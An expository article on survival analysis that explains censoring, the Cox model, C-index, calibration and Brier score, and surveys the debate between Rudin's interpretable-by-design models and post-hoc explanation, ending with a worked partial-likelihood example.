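# Interpretable-by-design models versus post-hoc explanation in high-stakes risk prediction: the case of survival analysis

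## Predicting time to an event, and two ways to understand a risk model

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, the failure of a transplanted kidney, the return of a cancer or a borrower's default on a loan. A survival model uses a person's characteristics at the start, such as age, blood pressure or income, to predict the time until the event, or the chance that it has not happened by each later time. Doctors use these predictions to choose treatments, and lenders use them to decide on loans. They and the people affected often want to know how the model produced a prediction.

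Two schools disagree about how to meet that demand. One builds models simple enough for a person to read directly. The other trains whatever model predicts best, even if nobody can follow it, and then uses a separate method to explain its predictions. This dispute exists throughout machine learning, but it has some distinct features in survival analysis, starting with the data.

### Patients who leave before the event

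Suppose a hospital follows four patients for ten months after an operation. Patient 1 dies in month 2. Patient 2 is alive when she moves away in month 4, and the hospital loses contact with her. Patient 3 dies in month 6. Patient 4 is still alive when the study ends. What share of such patients survives beyond month 6?

Dropping patient 2 leaves three patients, one of whom survives past month 6, so the estimated survival is 33%. This ignores the four months she is known to have survived. Counting her as a survivor gives 50%, but assumes she lived through two further months that nobody observed. The standard remedy, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, counts each patient for as long as they were observed. In month 2, four patients are at risk and one dies, so estimated survival falls to 75%. In month 6, only patients 3 and 4 are still under observation and one of them dies,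 which halves the estimate to 37.5%.

The times of patients 2 and 4 are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event and the analyst knows only a lower bound on the true time. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulated event times for 1,000 people, with settings that censor about 31% of them on average. The true median time was 25. The Kaplan–Meier method gave 25.09, and excluding the censored people gave 22.06. Excluding them makes the estimate too low because people with later events have more time to drop out first, so those who remain in the analysis disproportionately have early events.

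Counting patients who leave as healthy has the opposite effect and makes risk look too low. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared methods for predicting heart disease in 3.6 million patients of English general practices. Many machine-learning methods predict a yes-or-no outcome and treat a patient who left as one who stayed free of disease. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, for patients whose risk was about 10% on a conventional calculator, a random forest predicted between 2.9% and 9.2% and a neural network between 2.4% and 7.2%. Models always disagree somewhat about individuals, but both ranges lie below the conventional figure, as one would expect if the models had counted patients who left as healthy.

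The damage this does depends on how many people leave and why. *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* (Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2021) used American records of patients treated for depression. In one sample of 86,360 patients, 60.5% lacked a complete three-year record. The team predicted 21 outcomes under four ways of handling the leavers. The choice made little difference over one year, but the biases diverged over three. In a partly synthetic version of the data, the choice hardly affected how well models ranked patients as long as people left at random. When sicker patients were more likely to leave, the method that removed leavers who had not yet had the event but kept those who had did worse.

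Even the proper methods assume that people who leave a study face the same future risk as similar people who stay. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives the usual counterexample of patients who withdraw from a drug trial because the drug is poisoning them or their condition is getting worse. An analyst can relax the assumption somewhat by requiring only that leavers face the same risk as stayers with the same recorded characteristics. But the observed data generally cannot show whether even this weaker version holds, because checking it would require the missing event times.

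A different problem arises when another event rules out the one being predicted, as when a patient dies before relapsing or a borrower repays early and so can't default. Statisticians call these events competing risks, and an analyst who treats them as ordinary censoring overstates the chance of the predicted event. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which this mistake raised the estimated five-year probability of relapse from 0.316 to 0.515.

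### Survival, hazard and the Cox model

Two functions describe the time to an event. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard, h(t), is the momentary rate of the event at time t among people who have not yet had it. If the hazard of death is 0.02 per month, about 2% of the people alive at the start of a month die during it.

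Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), which is the area under the hazard curve. It determines survival through the formula

S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard of 0.02 per month, the cumulative hazard after five months is 0.10 and survival is exp(−0.10), or about 90.5%. The cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Clark and colleagues describe 825 women with ovarian cancer, of whom 29% survived five years, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.24. They suggest reading the cumulative hazard as the number of events expected per person if the event could happen repeatedly.

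Because either function fixes the other, a model can work with whichever is more convenient. The British statistician David Cox chose the hazard. His model, from 1972, is

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ).

Here x₁ to xₚ are the person's characteristics and b₁ to bₚ are weights estimated from the data. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of someone whose characteristics are all at their reference values. It can vary over time in any way, and the characteristics only scale it up or down. Their effects add on the log-hazard scale and multiply on the hazard itself, so a one-unit increase in x₁ multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁), which is the hazard ratio. In a lung-cancer trial that Clark and colleagues analyse, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.58 for relapse, so at any moment the relapse rate was 42% lower in the group given both treatments. The standard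 Cox model assumes that such ratios stay constant over time, which is called the proportional hazards assumption.

To get from hazards to survival, note that multiplying the hazard by some factor r at every moment also multiplies the cumulative hazard by r. Survival then becomes exp(−r × H₀(t)), which equals the baseline survival raised to the power r:

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ).

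For example, suppose baseline survival at five years is 0.90. Two yes-or-no risk factors, A and B, occur independently of each other, and each triples the hazard.

| Factors present | Added to log-hazard | Hazard relative to baseline | Cumulative hazard | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.90 |
| A only | 1.10 | 3 | 0.316 | 0.729 |
| B only | 1.10 | 3 | 0.316 | 0.729 |
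| Both | 2.20 | 9 | 0.948 | 0.387 |

Factor B adds 1.10 to every patient's log-hazard, but its effect on survival depends on the patient's other risk factors. For a patient without A, B lowers survival by 17 percentage points, from 0.90 to 0.729. For a patient who already has A, it lowers survival by 34 points, from 0.729 to 0.387. The model has no interaction term for A and B; the difference comes from the exponential that converts log-hazards into survival probabilities. In *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove that even a plain Cox model with independent variables shows interactions when its output is expressed as hazards or survival probabilities.

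### Judging the predictions

Comparing readable and unreadable models requires measuring how well each predicts, and the usual measures capture different things. The concordance index, or C-index, is by far the most common, and it shows how well a model ranks people by risk.

A model might give the four surgical patients described earlier risks of death within ten months of 60%, 30%, 80% and 20%. A pair is comparable only if the records show who died first. Patient 1 died before anyone else died or left, so all three pairs that include him count. Patient 3 died while patient 4 was still under observation, so that pair counts too. Patients 2 and 3 are not comparable, because patient 2 left before patient 3 died and we don't know which of them died first. Patients 2 and 4 are not comparable either, because both are censored. That leaves four pairs. The model gave the higher risk to the patient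 who died first in every pair except patients 1 and 3, so its C-index is 3/4, or 0.75. A value of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. With heavy censoring, this simple version tends to be too high, and a variant named after the statistician Hajime Uno reweights the pairs to correct for that.

Halving all four predicted risks changes the probabilities but not their order, so the C-index stays the same. The order is enough for a hospital that must rank patients for a scarce resource, but a doctor who tells a patient her five-year risk needs the number itself to be right. This requires calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a model that predicts a 70% chance of surviving the year for each of 100 patients, of whom only 50 survive. Calibration is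 not enough by itself either, since a model that predicted 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated for this group but could not tell which patients were at higher risk.

The Brier score responds to both kinds of failure. For each person, it takes the predicted probability of surviving to a chosen time, subtracts 1 if the person survived and 0 if not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. In the example of the 100 patients, predicting 70% gives a score of 0.29, while predicting 50% gives 0.25. Censoring complicates the calculation, since nobody knows whether a person who left in year two was alive in year five. The usual correction, which *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains, gives such people a weight of zero and counts the others more heavily to compensate. If only half of all people would still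 be under observation at five years, each person seen alive then counts twice. Averaging the score over the follow-up period gives the integrated Brier score.

Researchers rely heavily on measures of ranking. In a review of 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025, Lillelund and colleagues judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, often without stating what they assumed about censoring. Defenders of the C-index reply that models which improve on it frequently improve on other measures too. That is reasonable to expect but not guaranteed, as an audit outside medicine illustrates. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published models that predicted hard-drive failure, loan default and users abandoning an online community. None of the original papers had reported calibration. The hard-drive model had a published C-index of 0.958, close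 to a perfect ordering, yet the observed risk of failure exceeded its average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at one year and 2.1 points at three. These gaps are modest, and da Silva and Alvares calculated them only after reviewers asked. Still, the high C-index did not reflect them, and for a rare event a gap of one or two points can be a large part of the risk.

### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

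The Cox model assumes that effects add on the log-hazard scale and that hazard ratios stay constant over time. Machine-learning models drop one or both of these assumptions. A widely used one is the random survival forest, which combines many survival trees. The algorithm grows each tree from a random resample of the patients. At every branch, it considers a few randomly chosen variables and picks the yes-or-no question that best separates patients with good survival from those with poor survival. When the groups become small, it stops splitting and computes a survival curve for each group. A new patient is assigned to one group in every tree, and the forest's prediction is the average of those groups' curves.

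A person can follow one such tree, but a forest averages too many to hold in mind. *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* (Otieno, Häggström and Eriksson, 2026) tuned a forest on the records of 10,000 Swedish stroke patients, and the search selected 689 trees. The forest's advantage is flexibility. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2025) simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that helped at first and harmed later, as an effective but very invasive therapy might. The fitted Cox model had to give the treatment one hazard ratio for all times, so it missed the reversal, which the forest detected.

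Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. The forest is a black box in the first sense. Even a short formula can be a black box if a company keeps it secret.

A model is interpretable by design when its builders constrain its form so that a person can read how the inputs produce the prediction. The constraint may be a limit on the number of variables, a requirement that risk never falls as some measurement rises, or a rule that each variable contributes separately to a sum. Rudin stresses that there is no universal standard for interpretability. It depends on the field and the reader, and models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

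Post-hoc explanation, by contrast, uses a separate method to explain a trained model's predictions and leaves the model unchanged. A local explanation concerns one person's prediction, which SHAP values, for example, divide into a contribution from each variable. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a population. Many methods change the model's inputs and record how its output changes, so they need no access to its inner workings.

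The two approaches differ most in faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can reproduce a model's output without being faithful. Suppose a black box predicts death from age alone, and a second model approximates it using grey hair and retirement. The two might agree for nearly everyone, but a person who relied on the second would still have a false idea of what the first computes. A model that is interpretable by design doesn't have this problem, because its formula generates the prediction. Readers may still misunderstand the formula, and it may describe the disease poorly.

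Both approaches are somewhat harder to apply in survival analysis. The model's output is a whole curve, so an explanation has to show when a variable matters as well as how much. In the two-factor example, at an earlier time when baseline survival is still 0.99, factor A alone lowers survival by 2 percentage points, compared with 17 at the later time, although its hazard ratio is 3 throughout. Censoring is another reason to examine how a model works. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues cite research in which members of marginalised groups were censored more often, which can lead a model to overestimate their survival.

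The field also has a standard interpretable model, the Cox model, which is more than fifty years old and still in daily use, although its coefficients take some care to read correctly. In many other areas of machine learning, researchers who want an interpretable alternative to a black box must first develop one, but in survival analysis the Cox model is already the default, and comparisons of new methods routinely include it. For example, *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data* (Burk, Zobolas and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the reference point for 18 other models.

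Doctors use cardiovascular risk scores to pick out people who may benefit from treatment to change their blood lipids. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, most of these scores, including QRISK3 in Britain and PREVENT in the United States, come from Cox models. An underestimate can leave a person without a drug that would have prevented a heart attack, while an overestimate can lead a healthy person to take unnecessary pills for years. A readable formula does not prevent these errors. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* rated QRISK3, PREVENT and the European score SCORE2 at high risk of bias in at least one respect each. One reason was that 12 of the 45 groups of patients used to develop SCORE2 had no record of non-fatal heart attacks and strokes, which the score is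 supposed to predict.

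## The argument for replacing explanations with interpretable models, and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 journal article. She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, lending or medicine, people should use a model that is interpretable by design instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She claims that explanations of black boxes mislead, and that black boxes are rarely more accurate than a well-built interpretable model. She needs both claims, because if black boxes saved many more lives, a hospital might reasonably accept poor explanations of them. Most of her examples are yes-or-no predictions about crime, but much of the reasoning also applies to survival models.

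### What goes wrong when people explain a black box

Suppose a hospital explains its black-box model with a simpler model that approximates it. If the simpler model gave the same prediction for every possible patient, the hospital could discard the black box and use the simpler model alone. If the hospital still needs the black box, the two models must give different predictions for some patients, and for those patients the explanation is wrong. An explanation that matches the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor usually can't tell whether her patient is one of them.

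This reasoning is sound for explanations that are themselves approximate models, but not all explanations are models. A patient's SHAP values, if computed exactly, sum to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction, so they summarise her prediction correctly, though the summary can be incomplete. Rudin thinks many so-called explanations are summaries like this and suggests calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead.

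An explanation can also use different variables from the model it explains. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. If the score falls with age along a curve, a straight line fits it badly, and race can appear to explain the error because it is correlated with age and criminal history in these data. COMPAS might still treat racial groups unequally, but ProPublica's model could not establish which inputs COMPAS uses.

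Other explanations leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier, but they don't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, describe a similar problem in lending. A rejected applicant may learn that factors A and B were important, but not how the lender used them or whether other factors counted.

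People often have relevant information that the model doesn't use, and a black box makes it hard to take this information into account. The COMPAS score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh alongside the score. Rudin thinks many judges may not know that the charge is left out, and a judge who assumes the score already reflects it will give the charge too little weight. With a published Cox model, a doctor can see whether smoking is in the formula. If it isn't, she can raise a smoker's predicted hazard, allowing for any effect of smoking that the other variables already capture.

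Finally, a complicated procedure gives people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 items of information. If each of 130 items had an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three items. Most errors on the longer form probably matter little, and a wrong age affects the result more in a three-item rule. But a defendant has far more entries to check on the longer form, and without the formula he can't tell which of them affect his score. Adding an explanation also gives the developers a second model to troubleshoot.

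Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

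On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. The list is crude in ways that anyone can see. It predicts an arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record, and a defence lawyer can point this out to the judge.

However, COMPAS is an awkward example for a general argument against complicated models. Rudin reports that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. Publication alone would therefore solve several of the problems above. Publishing a random survival forest would help less, because it has too many trees for anyone to follow. Typing errors on long forms are a separate problem, because a published Cox model with 130 variables would lead to just as many.

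### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less interpretable to be more accurate. She makes this claim mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or the number of missed payments. She finds that simple and complicated methods usually perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared the variables carefully.

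Rudin came to this view through her work on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the power company's engineers could comment on a logistic regression, and that their comments helped the team fix the dataset and refine the problem. In projects like this, interpretability improves accuracy. Comparisons on a fixed benchmark don't capture this benefit because nobody revises the data.

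She also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, described what he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

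error of the model ≤ error of the best model + θ.

If θ is 0.01, for example, the set includes every model within one percentage point of the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can read.

A loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO illustrates the effect. Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on it. Six of them correctly predicted whether an applicant would default 72% to 74% of the time, but the models relied on different information. Scrambling an external estimate of each applicant's risk raised the error of a model that combines many decision trees by 18%, but raised that of logistic regression by only 2%. Logistic regression depended most on the share of their available credit that applicants were using, and scrambling that variable raised its error by 23%. Scrambling it made no difference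 to the error of the most accurate of the seven, a readable model built from small additive parts.

These results support Rudin's argument, but they also show limits to what a reader can learn from any one model, even an interpretable one. An applicant who reads the additive model learns how the lender scored her, but not which facts about borrowers really matter. Equally good models can also score the same applicant differently, so her score may depend on which one the lender happened to choose. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

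### When the argument holds

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved that a set of good models contains simple ones under three conditions. Every complicated model must have a simple one close to it, models close to each other must have similar errors, and the set must be large enough to hold several well-separated groups of neighbouring models. Each group then contains a simple model. Having many good models does not by itself guarantee this.

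A large class of models is more likely to contain a good simple model when a larger share of its models are good. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 1% of the models are good and that the class includes 500 simple ones scattered through it at random. The chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only one model in 100,000 is good, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove a result of this kind and acknowledge that random scattering is artificial, since people don't choose simple models at random.

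They also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how models perform across the whole population, which nobody can observe, so the available evidence is indirect. If several very different methods perform about equally well on the same data, the set of good models is probably large, and searching for a simple one is worthwhile.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that the set is often large because of noise, meaning that people with identical recorded characteristics have different outcomes. Two patients of the same age with the same tumour may die years apart because of things that nobody measured or could have predicted.

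The explanation depends on how analysts choose models. If a model is wrong for 10% of people and chance then reverses a quarter of all outcomes, the model is wrong for 30% (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25). For right-or-wrong predictions, the variance of the error is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.21. With more variance, a model's performance on the training data predicts its performance on new people less well, and a complicated model is more likely to learn chance patterns in the sample. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices this and switches to simpler ones. A larger fraction of these simpler models perform close to the best among them, so an even simpler good model may exist.

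Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested parts of this account experimentally. When they added noise to four datasets, the decision trees that did best on held-out data became shallower. Across 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the models became more complicated. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on such experiments. Their main results concern yes-or-no predictions scored as right or wrong, and they are unsure how far the results extend to other measures of error. Survival models use other measures, and censoring complicates the data. Because death and default are hard to predict years ahead, the theory gives a reason to expect that good simple survival models exist, but it does not prove that they do.

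The argument fails where there is little noise of this kind, as in image recognition. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complicated neural networks have a large advantage in this task. The argument also fails for explaining a black box, whose predictions come from a complicated function and contain no noise, because the same inputs always give the same answer. As Rudin and colleagues point out, a simple model imitating a particular black box will generally lose accuracy as it becomes simpler, while a simple model of the patients may lose little or nothing. A hospital could therefore have a readable model that predicts deaths as well as its black box does, even though no readable model explains the black box faithfully.

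The argument also depends on which models count as simple. Breiman believed that simple models were usually less accurate. Rudin thinks he had in mind only linear models and CART, his early tree-building algorithm, which chooses each split without searching for the best tree overall. Her definition includes additive models, which can capture a nonlinear effect of age, and trees optimised as a whole. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, told Breiman in 2001 that one of his scorecards had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin now considers it the norm for noisy data.

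Rudin and her colleagues have made both stronger and weaker versions of the claim. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) wrote that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. Rudin and colleagues (2024) argued more cautiously that interpretable models should be the default where outcomes are noisy and where studies of similar problems have shown that such models work, with exceptions where nobody has a practical way to build one. This narrower version is easier to defend and fits the theory better. For survival analysis, Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, endorse Rudin's preference but warn that the simplest point scores and rules may be too inaccurate for complex data such as genetic measurements.

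### Two proposed rules

Rudin suggests two rules that governments could adopt. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She argues that current European rules require only an explanation, and it is unclear whether that explanation has to be accurate or complete.

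She expects the ban to hurt companies that sell individual predictions, because a hospital or court has no reason to pay for a secret score when a free three-rule list predicts as well. As a remedy, she suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help.

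A regulator would have to decide what equal performance means. Two survival models can rank patients equally well even when one gives badly calibrated probabilities, so the answer could depend on the measure. Someone would also have to look for an interpretable alternative, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to look hard. The reporting rule avoids the first problem because nobody has to decide whether the models perform equally well, but a company could satisfy it by comparing its black box with a carelessly built interpretable model. Rudin complains that researchers already do something similar when they tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. She hopes the risk of public criticism would make companies report honestly.

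### What counts as interpretable

Both rules depend on people being able to recognise an interpretable model. Lipton (2016) doubts this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, because researchers use "interpretable" to mean several things and often do not define it. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians understand how the training procedure behaves.

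A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A Cox model with weights for 5,000 genes has the same form as one with five variables, and each weight has a definition, but nobody can keep them all in mind. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very large linear model. Even a single weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

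Rudin largely accepts the premise and leaves each field to set its own standard. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital choosing a model, since its doctors can say what they can use. It is less suitable for a law, which would have to set a standard in advance for many hospitals and kinds of reader.

Lipton's point also applies to post-hoc explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) uses it to argue against them, because different people need different things from an explanation and no single method provides them all. Lipton is more favourable to them. He thinks an explanation can be useful without revealing how a model works, and notes that people explain their own decisions even though nobody can follow how their brains work.

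His discussion also includes a well-known case that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. A doctor who can read the model can spot the strange effect of asthma, but she needs medical knowledge to explain it because the reason is not in the formula. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) argues more generally that even a fully transparent predictive model does not show what causes what. Rudin agrees and treats causation as a separate question.

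### Testing instead of explaining

Another group of critics thinks the debate puts too much weight on understanding. The philosopher Alex John London argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. London thinks that patients are better served by evidence that a model is accurate and reliable in the setting where doctors will use it, and that demanding explanations could leave them with less accurate models.

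Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the failures of current explanation methods. They recommend testing models thoroughly, on data from the hospital that built them and from elsewhere, and advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also caution against this requirement, because black boxes can currently meet it only with post-hoc methods. These critics share Rudin's distrust of explanations for individual patients, but they would allow a black box that passes the tests, whereas she concludes that it should be replaced.

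Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that a model can be both tested and understood, and should be tested in any case. They question the comparison with drugs, since hospitals let only trained specialists operate a radiography machine, partly because someone has to recognise when it goes wrong. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often enrol unrepresentative patients. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something medically absurd, researchers can drop the model before a trial.

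The asthma case supports them on one important point. The model was correct for patients who received the usual treatment, so a test on more records from similar hospitals would probably have confirmed its predictions. The danger was in using the model to change the treatment. A doctor reading the model could have noticed this beforehand. A randomised trial might also have revealed it, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without the care they needed.

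Inspecting a model doesn't show whether its probabilities are right for a new population. A Cox model can contain only sensible risk factors with sensible weights and still overestimate everyone's risk in a country with better hospitals. Only data from that country can show this. Checking a ten-year risk in new patients takes ten years, and treatments may change during that time, although researchers can use older records from elsewhere in the meantime. This delay makes it more valuable to catch the mistakes that inspection can reveal.

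Ghassemi and colleagues also doubt that doctors can judge explanations of individual predictions, and suspect that they will rely on unwarranted intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this worry applies mainly to images. If an explanation highlights part of a scan, a doctor may see a kidney there without knowing whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. But blood glucose in a patient record has a clear meaning, and a doctor can ask whether it makes sense as a reason for a high risk. Most survival models use such records, so the reply is relevant to them, but it assumes that the explanation has correctly identified glucose as the reason. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can be unfaithful, and they too advise using a simple readable model whenever possible.

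### The cost of building readable models

Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build. Part of the difficulty is computational. Doctors often use scores that assign a few whole-number points to each risk factor. If each of 20 factors can have any whole number from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰ (about 3 × 10²⁶) possible scores, too many to try one by one. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build such a score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the weights.

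Newer algorithms search much faster because they can prove that large groups of candidates do not contain the best model and skip them. CORELS found its rule list for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin and colleagues report 8.1 seconds for a small optimised tree on the FICO loan data and 3.15 seconds for an additive model. Finding every good model of a given type usually takes minutes for problems of reasonable size.

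The human work is harder to speed up. Somebody has to decide what interpretable means for the task, prepare meaningful variables and deal with the flaws that a readable model exposes. Rudin and colleagues say from experience that users are rarely satisfied with the first model because they can see what is wrong with it. They recommend letting experts browse the whole set of good models and choose one that fits their knowledge. Many organisations have no analysts with the training to do this. Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a national risk score that doctors will apply to millions of people, but less so for a small clinic that needs a model for a few hundred patients. Such a clinic can easily fit a Cox model with a handful of variables, and needs the extra work only if the model's assumptions prove too restrictive.

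### Explanations as a tool for developers

Post-hoc explanations may still be useful to the people who build and maintain models. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. The word refers to the equipment and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. She writes that either an interpretable model or an explanation of a black box would have revealed the problem. Ghassemi has also said that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on a talk she gave.

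Developers can use an imperfect explanation because they can check it. If an explanation indicates that the network relies on the word "portable", they can cover the word and see whether the predictions change. If the explanation is wrong, they lose an afternoon. A patient who receives an explanation of her own risk can't run such a test, and may make a decision based on it. This argument justifies using explanations to look for possible problems, but not to prove that a model is sound, since a method that misses some problems may find nothing wrong with a bad model.

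Recent theoretical work raises doubts even about using post-hoc explanations for auditing. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that current explanations of individual predictions convey no tangible information unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. Suppose an explanation attributes five percentage points of a patient's risk to her blood pressure. If the model could behave in any way for slightly different patients, she cannot infer from this figure what it would predict if her blood pressure were a little lower. The paper therefore argues that such explanations, in their current form, are unlikely to be suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses.

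*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) accepts that explanations rest on strong assumptions about the model and provide no way to check them, but argues that they become informative when developers supply the missing information with them. For the patient with high blood pressure, this could include evidence that the model's predictions change smoothly with blood pressure among people like her. To provide it, the developers would have to study the black box well beyond her prediction, and they would find that some models don't behave this way. They wouldn't need this evidence if they built a model with a smooth, separate effect for blood pressure from the start.

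## What the coefficients of a Cox model or point score tell the reader

A Cox model describes the separate effect of each predictor, such as blood pressure, with a single number called a coefficient. People call the Cox model interpretable mainly because of these coefficients. Knowing how they are estimated helps the reader interpret them correctly.

### Comparing each death with the people still at risk

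For each death, the procedure compares the person who died with everyone still under observation at that moment. Let rᵢ = exp(b₁xᵢ₁ + … + bₚxᵢₚ) be person i's hazard relative to the baseline. Given that one of the people at risk died, the probability that it was person i is

rᵢ / (sum of r over everyone still at risk).

The baseline hazard is the same for everybody at that moment, so it cancels out of the fraction (Liu, Zhang and Rudin, 2024, *FastSurvival*). Multiplying the fractions for all the deaths gives the partial likelihood, and the fitted coefficients are the ones that maximize it.

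Suppose that only patient 3 of the four surgical patients in the opening example has diabetes, and let r be the hazard ratio for diabetes. All four are at risk in month 2, when patient 1 dies. Given that one of the four dies then, the probability that it is patient 1 is 1/(3 + r). Only patients 3 and 4 are still at risk in month 6, when patient 3 dies. Given that one of the two dies then, the probability that it is patient 3 is r/(1 + r).

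| Hazard ratio r | Month 2 | Month 6 | Partial likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 1.73 | 0.211 | 0.634 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.909 | 0.070 |

The product is largest when r is 1.73, so the coefficient is log(1.73), or 0.55. Patient 2, who left in month 4, counts in the first comparison but not the second. The estimate depends only on the order of the times, so it would be the same if patient 3 had died in month 9 instead.

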